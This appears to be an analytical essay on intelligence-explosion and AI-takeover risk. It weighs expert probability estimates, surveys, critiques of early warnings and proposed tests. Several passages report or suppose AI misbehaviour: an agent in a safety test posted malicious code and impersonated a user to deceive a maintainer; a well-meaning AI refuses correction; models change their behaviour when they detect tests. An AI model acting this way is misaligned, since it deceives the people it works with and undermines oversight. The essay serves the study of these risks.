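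Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano considered his most important statement to be that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow it down. He thought it reasonably likely that a takeover would kill many people, and that even if it didn't, it would more or less end human self-determination.

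A few days later, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within that year at roughly one in three if companies didn't slow down. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

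These two numbers show that one person can give quite different odds to an intelligence explosion and to the danger from it. If a takeover could happen only after superintelligence arrived, they would imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once it did. That is a rough reading, because he attached different conditions to the two numbers and because AI might take control without being superintelligent. But it suggests he thinks people would probably keep control even after superintelligence arrived, at least for the rest of that year.

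Christiano's reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and METR's findings on Anthropic. In Toronto he also described a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then posed as another user to persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Such incidents show that current agents will deceive people to finish a task. They don't establish whether the chance of a takeover is 1% or 50%, and Christiano offered no calculation linking them to a probability.

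Hinton said in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, but he gave no probability. He compared people supervising it to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

### Researchers who expect something more ordinary

The most influential alternative view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They intend their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation for how people should treat the technology. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, presents it as a reply both to those who expect AI to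 end work and to those who expect it to end human life.

*AI as Normal Technology* bases much of its case on the difference between capability and power. It argues that people are powerful because of their tools, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once you separate what a system can do from what it can bring about in the world. Exam and benchmark scores are also a poor guide to economic effects. The paper lists many ways to control AI besides alignment, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. It recommends making society more resilient instead of trying to stop AI from spreading, because keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

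This argument is stronger against the danger claim than against the explosion claim. Hospitals and banks may well adopt AI slowly, because they have rules to follow and a lot to lose. But an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, where staff can adopt a new model the day it is ready and have already handed work over to AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI research will speed up and still doubt that the resulting systems would soon gain much power outside the laboratory.

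LeCun is more dismissive, and put the probability of doom below 1% in a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence without new methods that give them an understanding of the physical world. That argument is about how soon danger could arrive, and his long-run optimism relies more on his claim that machines would lack the drives evolution gave people.

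Someone can take the danger seriously without expecting runaway growth. Ord, for example, has written about existential risk for years but questions the models in which growth becomes infinite.

### Surveys and tournaments

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%.

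The survey asked other participants how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome as a whole. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the result suggests that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine, and that many answers were loose impressions.

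The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53% of the survey's respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its summary goes a little further than the survey question. AI Impacts asked how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, *if* AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents could agree with this while thinking that such automation was a century away. The 53% also includes everyone who chose "about even chance", an option that covered 41% to 60%.

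In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on various risks spent months debating each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two sides hardly changed their forecasts, though the organisers had hoped they would persuade each other.

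They underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The researchers in the 2023 survey also underestimated the pace. They gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself, but AI agents at Anthropic were already doing considerably more than that in 2026.

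These groups may have underestimated the pace of AI progress without underestimating the danger, since a person can be wrong about when an AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people will keep control of it. When the tournament's organisers checked the early results, they found no clear link between a person's accuracy on short-term questions and that person's estimate of existential risk. Faster progress does leave less time to prepare, however, which is a reason to raise the estimates.

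Newer surveys cover the pace of AI and people's reasons for their views more than extinction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel of experts which of several scenarios the world would most resemble by 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario when the time came. The same year, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in the argument that AI could take over, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might have ignored the arguments because the subject seemed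 far-fetched.

The best-known estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. The table includes a 2020 estimate by Ord, as reported in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next century | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
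| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| LeCun, 2023 | "Doom" | Not given | Below 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |

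### Building a probability step by step

One way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps and multiply. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion, a 40% chance that AI systems would then take control, and a 30% chance that those systems would have goals that ruin humanity's future:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

Each step's probability must be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. The 40% is therefore the chance of a takeover in a world where an explosion has occurred, not the chance of a takeover in general. The result is also very sensitive to modest changes in these numbers. If every step were 20 percentage points more likely, the answer would be 21%, and if every step were 20 points less likely, it would be 0.6%, a 35-fold difference.

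A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a second route, in which AI takes control with good goals but won't let anyone correct it:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In the paper, p₁ is the chance that AI transforms the economy, but here it can be the chance of an intelligence explosion. If p₄, the chance that a well-meaning system refuses correction, is 20%, the second route adds 2.8 percentage points and the total becomes 8.8%. Neither route includes disasters that happen without a sudden takeover, such as gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts these separately and warns that multiplying the same list of factors for every mechanism hides the differences between them. If humanity had a 5% chance of losing its future in a world with no explosion, that would add another 2.5 points. The total would then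 be 11.3%, nearly double the original 6%, with no change to the three numbers used to calculate that 6%.

### Asking how humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and find four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
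- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier protections have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The three philosophers use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI merely holding political power, so some of the takeovers Christiano fears would not qualify.

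People's estimates of the same risk depend heavily on how the question is put, because people tend to give low probabilities to anything that sounds speculative. If someone who gives 30% to every such claim is asked about four speculative steps towards destruction, they will put the chance of destruction at 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If the same person is asked about four speculative ways of surviving, they will give each a 70% chance of failing and put the chance of destruction at 0.7⁴, or 24%. The second answer is about 30 times the first, although the person has been equally sceptical both times.

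The two answers can't both be right. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a technical plateau must also accept a 70% chance that scientific barriers won't stop extremely powerful AI, however speculative that sounds. Asking the question both ways is therefore a useful check on any estimate, including a low one reached by doubting every step.

Cappelen and his co-authors want to shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who they think usually criticise stories of destruction without saying how humanity will survive. They argue that stories of survival face serious problems too. For example, a ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country would have a reason to break it. They conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk has to be unreasonably confident in these survival stories.

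That conclusion is too strong. To get the risk below 1%, each of the four protections needs only about a 68% chance of working, which a reasonable person could believe. The result also depends on how many protections are counted. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably list slow adoption, restricted access, audits and ordinary security separately. If each protection had only a 30% chance of working, the risk would be about 6% with eight protections, compared with 24% with four. But the protections may not be independent. A fast explosion would mean there had been no technical plateau, and would also leave less time to agree on a ban, align the systems or build reliable oversight, so all four could fail for the same reason.

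### How far to trust the experts

Expert opinion is good evidence that an intelligence explosion deserves serious study. People who build AI systems see failures and successes that never reach the public, and many of them can explain why they think an explosion is possible. If the idea rested on a simple technical mistake, some of the field's strongest researchers would probably have found it by now.

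Researchers' and forecasters' estimates are weak evidence for any particular probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom, and that the estimates rely on theory and judgment about events that have never happened. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody can build up that kind of record on human extinction.

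The danger also depends on matters outside most AI researchers' expertise, such as whether armies would obey a machine, how governments would respond to an emergency, and how quickly a country can replace a power grid. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners, about whether AI could end humanity. More famous researchers joining either side wouldn't settle this, since they are mostly judging the same evidence.

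Some decisions come out the same across most of the range of estimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor went too far when they argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths in today's population of about eight billion, which would justify a lot of spending on research and preparation. The decision whether to halt AI development depends more on the estimate. Someone who accepts 0.38% over the rest of the century could reasonably oppose a halt because of the medical and economic progress that would be lost, but carrying on would be hard to justify for someone who accepts Christiano's 10% over the next year.

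## Were the early warnings speculative excess?

The early warnings were speculative, and most of the dates attached to them were wrong, but the usual accusations don't refute the argument behind them. Critics say that the people who gave them lacked expertise, repeated religious prophecy in technical language, helped the AI industry promote itself, or drew attention away from present harms. A warning could be correct even if all of these criticisms were true. Critics also say that nobody can test the claim and that sixty years have passed without a demonstration, and these two objections do bear on whether the claim is true.

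### A cosmologist talking about computers

The complaint about expertise fits Hawking best. He was a cosmologist who had never built an AI system, and newspapers reported his opinion because he was famous. Expertise matters most when a speaker asks for trust, for example when predicting the arrival of human-level AI, but Hawking told people to distrust anyone who claimed to know when that would happen. His account of how machines would overtake people was an argument that anyone could examine, and he had published it with Stuart Russell, an AI expert.

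Others disputed the argument itself. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, the computing professor Mark Bishop said that computers fundamentally lack understanding and consciousness. In 1950, Turing had answered a similar objection from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He expected most people to accept a test of behaviour instead. The danger also depends on behaviour, because a machine that can design a better machine or a new weapon has the same effect whether or not it understands what it is doing.

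Hawking gave experts little to refute beyond Good's argument. His anthill analogy makes the danger of an indifferent machine easy to picture, but it is no reason to think an intelligence explosion more likely.

Hawking did bring the argument an audience, and his 2014 warning was still drawing attention five years after his death. The New York Post ran a story about it in May 2023, and the fact-checking site Snopes then confirmed that he had said it. The case for an intelligence explosion would be just as strong if he had never spoken, so his lack of expertise can't weaken it.

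### Prophecy in technical language

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a movement that Geraci, a scholar of religion, named "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci finds that the movement has the same structure as Jewish and Christian texts such as Revelation. Its members see mind and body as separate and feel trapped in biological minds, which learn slowly and die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines.

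This describes its main targets well, since the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both expected machine intelligence to spread across the universe, with transformed humans taking part. The warnings fit the description less well. Good's argument doesn't promise anyone immortality, although Geraci and Robinson mention him as a forerunner and he did write that people would probably build "the deus ex machina" in their own image. Hawking expected machines to supersede people rather than save them.

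Even a perfect match with apocalyptic religion wouldn't make the claim false. Descriptions of nuclear war also sound like Revelation, and nuclear weapons exist. The resemblance may explain why people find the story so gripping, which is a reason to give less weight to how strongly anyone believes it. But it doesn't help us estimate how quickly AI research gets harder. Geraci and Robinson don't treat the resemblance as a refutation either. They write that humanity's fate will be "up for grabs" if machines come to think a thousand times faster than people.

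### Hype and distraction

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that the technology industry has built a culture of overpromising, and that institutes studying AI hazards help spread its speculations. Some company leaders have talked this way. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). More than a year later, investigators with access to Anthropic's internal data could establish only that progress there had probably doubled in speed.

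Commercial hype can explain why companies repeat the idea, but not where it came from. I. J. Good spoke of machines exterminating humanity in 1959, long before anyone could raise money for an AI company, and Stephen Hawking was not selling AI when he gave his warning in 2014. Even when a company does profit from a warning, that doesn't make the warning false.

Grba makes one argument about whether the claim is true. He sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would decide for itself to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom argues that power is useful as a means to almost any goal, so a system could seek it without making it an ultimate purpose. Grba also says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge. Bostrom's book does model the process with an equation, although the equation's assumptions are open to serious criticism.

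The AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, and that it comes from the same people who have invested in AI companies. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this diversion and found few. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT's success explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if Gebru were right.

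These examples can't show that no attention was lost, and Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some trade-offs are likely. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. But the critics Swoboda and colleagues discuss haven't measured a loss of attention either.

Whether the warnings are a distraction also depends on whether they are true. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative" and said that it takes the focus away from things that matter now. Her second complaint is reasonable if she is right about the probability, but if the probability is substantial, extinction is one of the things that matter now. Calling the warnings a distraction is therefore not evidence of how likely extinction is. The accusation also doesn't apply to Turing or Good, because no AI was in use in their day to do any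 harm.

### Sixty years without a demonstration

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes the claim itself. As of November 2025, he counted "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described sixty years earlier. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that humans had devised every major advance in AI design. He concluded that sixty years without an instance should make everyone more sceptical.

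His count was right, and no explosion has happened since. But Good was predicting what would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can, and no such machine existed during those sixty years. Believers and sceptics would both have expected nothing to happen without one. The absence of an explosion is therefore evidence against Good's dates, but hardly any evidence against the mechanism he described.

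One of the two charts El Louadi uses to support his case shows AI improving along a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated that line with a formula in which improvement depends only on computing power, so the chart couldn't have shown AI speeding up its own development.

The other chart compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Spending rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the models are improving.

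El Louadi's account of AI's abilities was out of date within a year. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. In September, up to 10,000 OpenAI agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts in October. It is now very hard to argue that AI can't do original research, though none of this is an intelligence explosion.

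Klainerman, a mathematician, finds these achievements impressive but doesn't think they show that an explosion is coming. He accepts that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, which can make it better at the next rewrite. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. But he distinguishes improving parts of a system from a process that sustains itself without people. He compares the problem to the origin of life, where chemists have spent seventy years making components of a cell but have never assembled a living one. Reactions that work separately can fail when combined.

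The comparison is a good warning against assuming that separate demonstrations add up to a working process. But AI companies already run a process that regularly produces better AI, so they don't have to start one from nothing. They are handing it over to machines one task at a time, which is more like replacing the parts of a living cell while it stays alive. The handover might still fail at the last few tasks.

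Klainerman also doubts that systems trained towards fixed objectives can invent new frameworks of thought, and he asks what objective would lead a machine to discover calculus. Natural selection had no such objective either, yet it produced people who discovered calculus, so the lack of one doesn't rule out such discoveries. His example from algebra is more persuasive. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, which transformed the subject. If AI can do work like Abel's but not like Galois's, its research might accelerate until it needs a new framework and then slow down.

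From now on, the absence of an intelligence explosion will be stronger evidence against one than it was in 2025, because AI now does enough AI research that a strong feedback loop, if one exists, should become visible.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

El Louadi adds that the danger from superintelligence, unlike job losses, doesn't meet ordinary scientific standards of demonstration and falsifiability. This is partly true of extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. But people could measure how an explosion changed the pace of research, and several early writers gave dates that we can now check.

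In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a very similar game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. The table shows the results of 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. Some models had instructions to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang.

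| System | Interrogator chose correctly | At most 70%, as Turing forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 79% | No |

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. When given a persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the humans did, far more than he had predicted. But ELIZA, which follows simple rules, came within seven percentage points of his threshold, so meeting it is weak evidence of intelligence.

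Turing also thought the computer would need storage for about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary computers had that much by 2000, but it was far too little. Llama 3.1 contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at 16 binary digits each.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) used a harder version of the game, with no time limit, and an older model, GPT-4, but only one participant mistook the model for a person. That doesn't contradict Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes. It also fits his more cautious forecast, from a 1952 BBC discussion, that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* identifies that discussion as his last recorded statement on the subject. He was too optimistic about the five-minute test,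 but machines may pass the unrestricted one sooner than he predicted.

Turing presented all this as belief. He defended publishing conjectures because they suggest useful research, and thought they did no harm "provided it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". He met that condition, so it is hard to accuse him of excess.

Good is easier to accuse of speculative excess. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and none has been built yet. A reasonable forecast can still turn out wrong, but he had little basis for this one or for his earlier guess of 1978. He also overstated his case by writing that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He did better on the technology. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's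 leading systems are enormous artificial neural networks.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That window has four years left. If he was wrong, he expected that computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the complex work of designing it, and that nothing would ever "wake up". Chips kept improving, so at least this obstacle did not appear.

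But people have had far more warning than Vinge expected. He imagined a sudden awakening that might surprise even the researchers, whose previous models had all been "catatonic". Instead, AI has passed through years of systems that were better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Turing, Good and others expected intelligent machines too early. Vinge repeats a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. But forecasters in 2022 and 2023 made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be slower than it was, so the earlier record is not a good reason to add years to any new forecast.

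### Toffler and the experts who said no

Toffler didn't predict an intelligence explosion in *Future Shock*, so most of the accusations don't apply to him, but the complaint about untestable claims does. Dan Luu, who scored well-known futurists' predictions on a blog, found most of Toffler's too vague to score. Toffler wrote that no serious futurist deals in "predictions", and asked readers to imagine the word "probably" before every "will". He admitted that some of the inventions he described would never materialise, but added that if none of them did, others, "perhaps even more unsettling, will", a claim that hardly any future could prove wrong.

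He also defended speculation by listing experts who had ruled out inventions shortly before they appeared, an argument people still use. The astronomer Simon Newcomb said no combination of known materials and forces could make a practical flying machine. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933, nine years before the first chain reaction, that nobody would ever release its energy. The AI critic Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and less than two years later he lost to one written by a student.

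The list shows that experts can be badly wrong when they call something impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction is right, because Toffler included only the dismissals that failed. Suppose experts dismiss a hundred proposed inventions and five of them later work. A list of those five would make the experts look unreliable, although they were right 95% of the time. A fair record would also include the dismissals that held up, such as those of perpetual-motion machines, and the enthusiasts' failed predictions, such as Good's guess of 1978.

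Rutherford's mistake does support a more limited lesson. When a technology would be very dangerous if it worked, one expert's confidence that it won't work is a poor reason to stop studying it.

### When a speculative claim deserves action

Turing's rule about labelling conjectures covers when a writer may speculate, but not when a government should act on the speculation. Waiting for proof is a bad policy if the proof would be the disaster itself, but no government could act on every danger that nobody has disproved.

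The usual approach is to multiply:

expected loss = probability of the loss × size of the loss

A programme that reduced the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would prevent about eight million expected deaths among people alive today, which would justify a very large budget.

This method fails when people can make the stakes as large as they like. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain that he is lying. But unless the probability you give to his carrying out the threat falls as fast as the number of victims grows, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the right decision.

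Arguments about existential risk can go wrong in the same way, because they can count everyone who might ever live. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths among people alive today, too few to justify a large programme. If the future could contain a million billion people, the same chance means a million expected lives lost, even though the evidence for the danger is no better.

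One proposed solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But the threshold would be arbitrary, and people could dismiss a serious risk by dividing it into enough small ones. Another is to treat a claim as less believable the larger its stakes, since enormous numbers are easy to invent. That answers the mugger's argument, but nobody has a precise rule for how quickly belief should fall as the stakes rise.

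Tiny probabilities also give little guidance about what to do. In 1965 Good wrote that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and by 1998 he suspected that the machine would mean extinction. With stakes that large, the first view could justify unlimited spending to build the machine, and the second unlimited spending to prevent it. If each view is supported only by a guessed probability of one in a billion, they give no reason to prefer either policy.

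The case for preparing for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on probabilities as small as one in a billion. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI is about one in 260, nearly four million times as high, and it makes the risk serious even if we count only people alive today. Critics can fairly say that such figures are partly guesswork. But a lack of good evidence doesn't show that the true figure is many thousands of times lower, as it would have to be for the risk to be a case of Pascal's mugging.

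The amount of evidence needed to justify a warning also depends on the proposed response. Good wanted an association to study the subject, and Hawking and his co-authors wanted more research. People would have lost little by granting either request if the danger had turned out to be imaginary. They would lose far more from a worldwide halt to AI development, which Good's argument alone would not have justified.

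Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's simple answer to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer: "don't build one." People could follow that advice only if they recognised such a machine before they finished building it, and they are more likely to recognise it if someone has already thought about what it might do.

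## What evidence could settle the question?

No single measurement could settle whether an intelligence explosion is an existential risk, because the argument that it is has several steps, and any of them could fail. An observation tests a step only if people who accept that step and people who doubt it expect different results. Rising benchmark scores settle little, since almost everyone now expects AI to keep improving. Even Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which argues against a runaway process, predicts that within a few years AI will be 95% reliable at many tasks it used to manage 1–5% of the time.

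| Step | What to observe | What believers expect | What sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | The pace of progress with chips and staff held roughly constant | It keeps rising | It rises once, then levels off |
| Improvements compound | How much each generation of AI researchers can improve the same model | Gains grow faster than the work gets harder | Gains stay flat or grow too slowly |
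| Bottlenecks don't stop the process | The effect of adding AI researchers without adding chips | Research keeps speeding up | The benefit soon runs out |
| AI pursues goals nobody intended | Behaviour in realistic work as models gain ability and freedom | Misconduct persists or becomes harder to detect | Misconduct becomes rarer, even when nobody is watching |

### Does progress keep getting faster?

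A company's models may improve faster because AI is doing more of the research, but also because the company bought more chips, hired more people or had a good idea. A paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists instead looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute (METR, 2026). Chan and colleagues consider this a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion. They think AI has not reached that point but is probably approaching it.

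A leading AI company could test whether better AI agents speed up research by holding one team's staff and chip supply fixed for a year and upgrading only its AI agents. If the team's progress kept speeding up, the agents would be the most likely cause. No leading company is likely to run the test across all its teams, because it would have to stop hiring and buying chips.

Without such an experiment, investigators have to correct for everything else that changed. METR did some of this when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. That rules out one alternative, but people at Anthropic may still have found an unusually good training method.

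AI progress has sped up before. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, almost two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. When Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures of progress, three of the measures had accelerated, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best. A single new technique would produce that one change of slope, but a strengthening feedback loop should produce more, so Anthropic's pace next year will be more informative than the doubling.

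Both sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as an acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives a checkable definition. It asked forecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would match the relative growth in "effective compute" over the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. This test would detect a threefold acceleration but not its cause, since a huge chip-building programme could also produce one.

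### Do the improvements compound?

*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI from November 2026, uses a simple equation to separate better models from a better way of improving them:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

The improver is whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes, such as a team of people, an AI agent or a fixed program. Recursive self-improvement, in the survey's sense, requires both the product and the improver to get better.

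The equation suggests two experiments. In the first, a company could have three successive generations of its research agents each improve the same old model, with the same chips and no human help. If the gains were 10%, 15% and 22%, the agents would be getting better at research. In the second, the company could have one generation improve three successively better models. If the gains fell from 10% to 8% and then 6%, the work would be getting harder. An explosion requires the agents' research ability to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, the comparison *r* represents in the growth model. Three generations would be a small sample, but the experiments would measure the two effects separately, which past data on AI progress can't do well.

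Most self-improving systems have so far levelled off quickly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that one well-known method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. Sceptics would expect larger systems to level off as well.

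Zhang and his co-authors adapt von Neumann's idea that machines must reach a critical complexity before they can build better ones. They propose that an AI system might need a sufficiently complete description of its own workings before it can keep improving itself. If so, failures in systems below that threshold would be weak evidence about larger systems above it. But a believer could then explain away any failure by saying that the system had not reached the threshold. To make the idea testable, someone would have to specify in advance how to recognise a system that has crossed it.

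### Would more AI researchers help without more chips?

The disagreement over bottlenecks is mostly about whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how far they can do so. Historical data are a poor guide because companies have usually added staff and chips at the same time.

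Effective research depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Let L be research labour and C be compute, both equal to 1 at the start, with compute given two-thirds of the weight. If labour can easily replace compute, effective research might be (L + 2C)/3. If it can replace compute only partly, effective research might be L^(1/3) × C^(2/3). If the two must stay in a fixed ratio, effective research is the smaller of L and C.

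| Change | Easy replacement | Partial replacement | Fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour and 10 times the compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 times the labour, same compute | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 34 | 4.6 | 1 |

All three formulas fit a company that expands everything tenfold, but they give very different answers for a company that increases its number of AI researchers a hundredfold without adding chips.

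An experiment would have to vary labour and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill have proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. This would be easier with AI agents than with people, because a company can run ten or a hundred identical copies of one agent. It could give the same problem to groups with few or many agents and few or many chips, and compare how much each group improved a model's efficiency.

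The company would also have to test the best ideas in a very large training run, because methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. Only a handful of companies could afford such a run. If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, the case for a software intelligence explosion would be much stronger.

### Do the intended goals survive?

The danger claim depends on whether models keep the goals their developers intended as they become more capable and people supervise them less. Developers could give each generation of models similar work with more freedom than the last, and count how often it deceives people or evades its limits. They could also let one model help train the next for several generations, then compare the last model's behaviour with the principles they gave the first. Small departures that grew with each generation would support the danger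 claim even if AI progress were slow.

Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Suppose a model with hidden aims passes 90% of such tests and a trustworthy one passes 99%. A pass is almost equally likely from either, but a failure is ten times as likely from the model with hidden aims.

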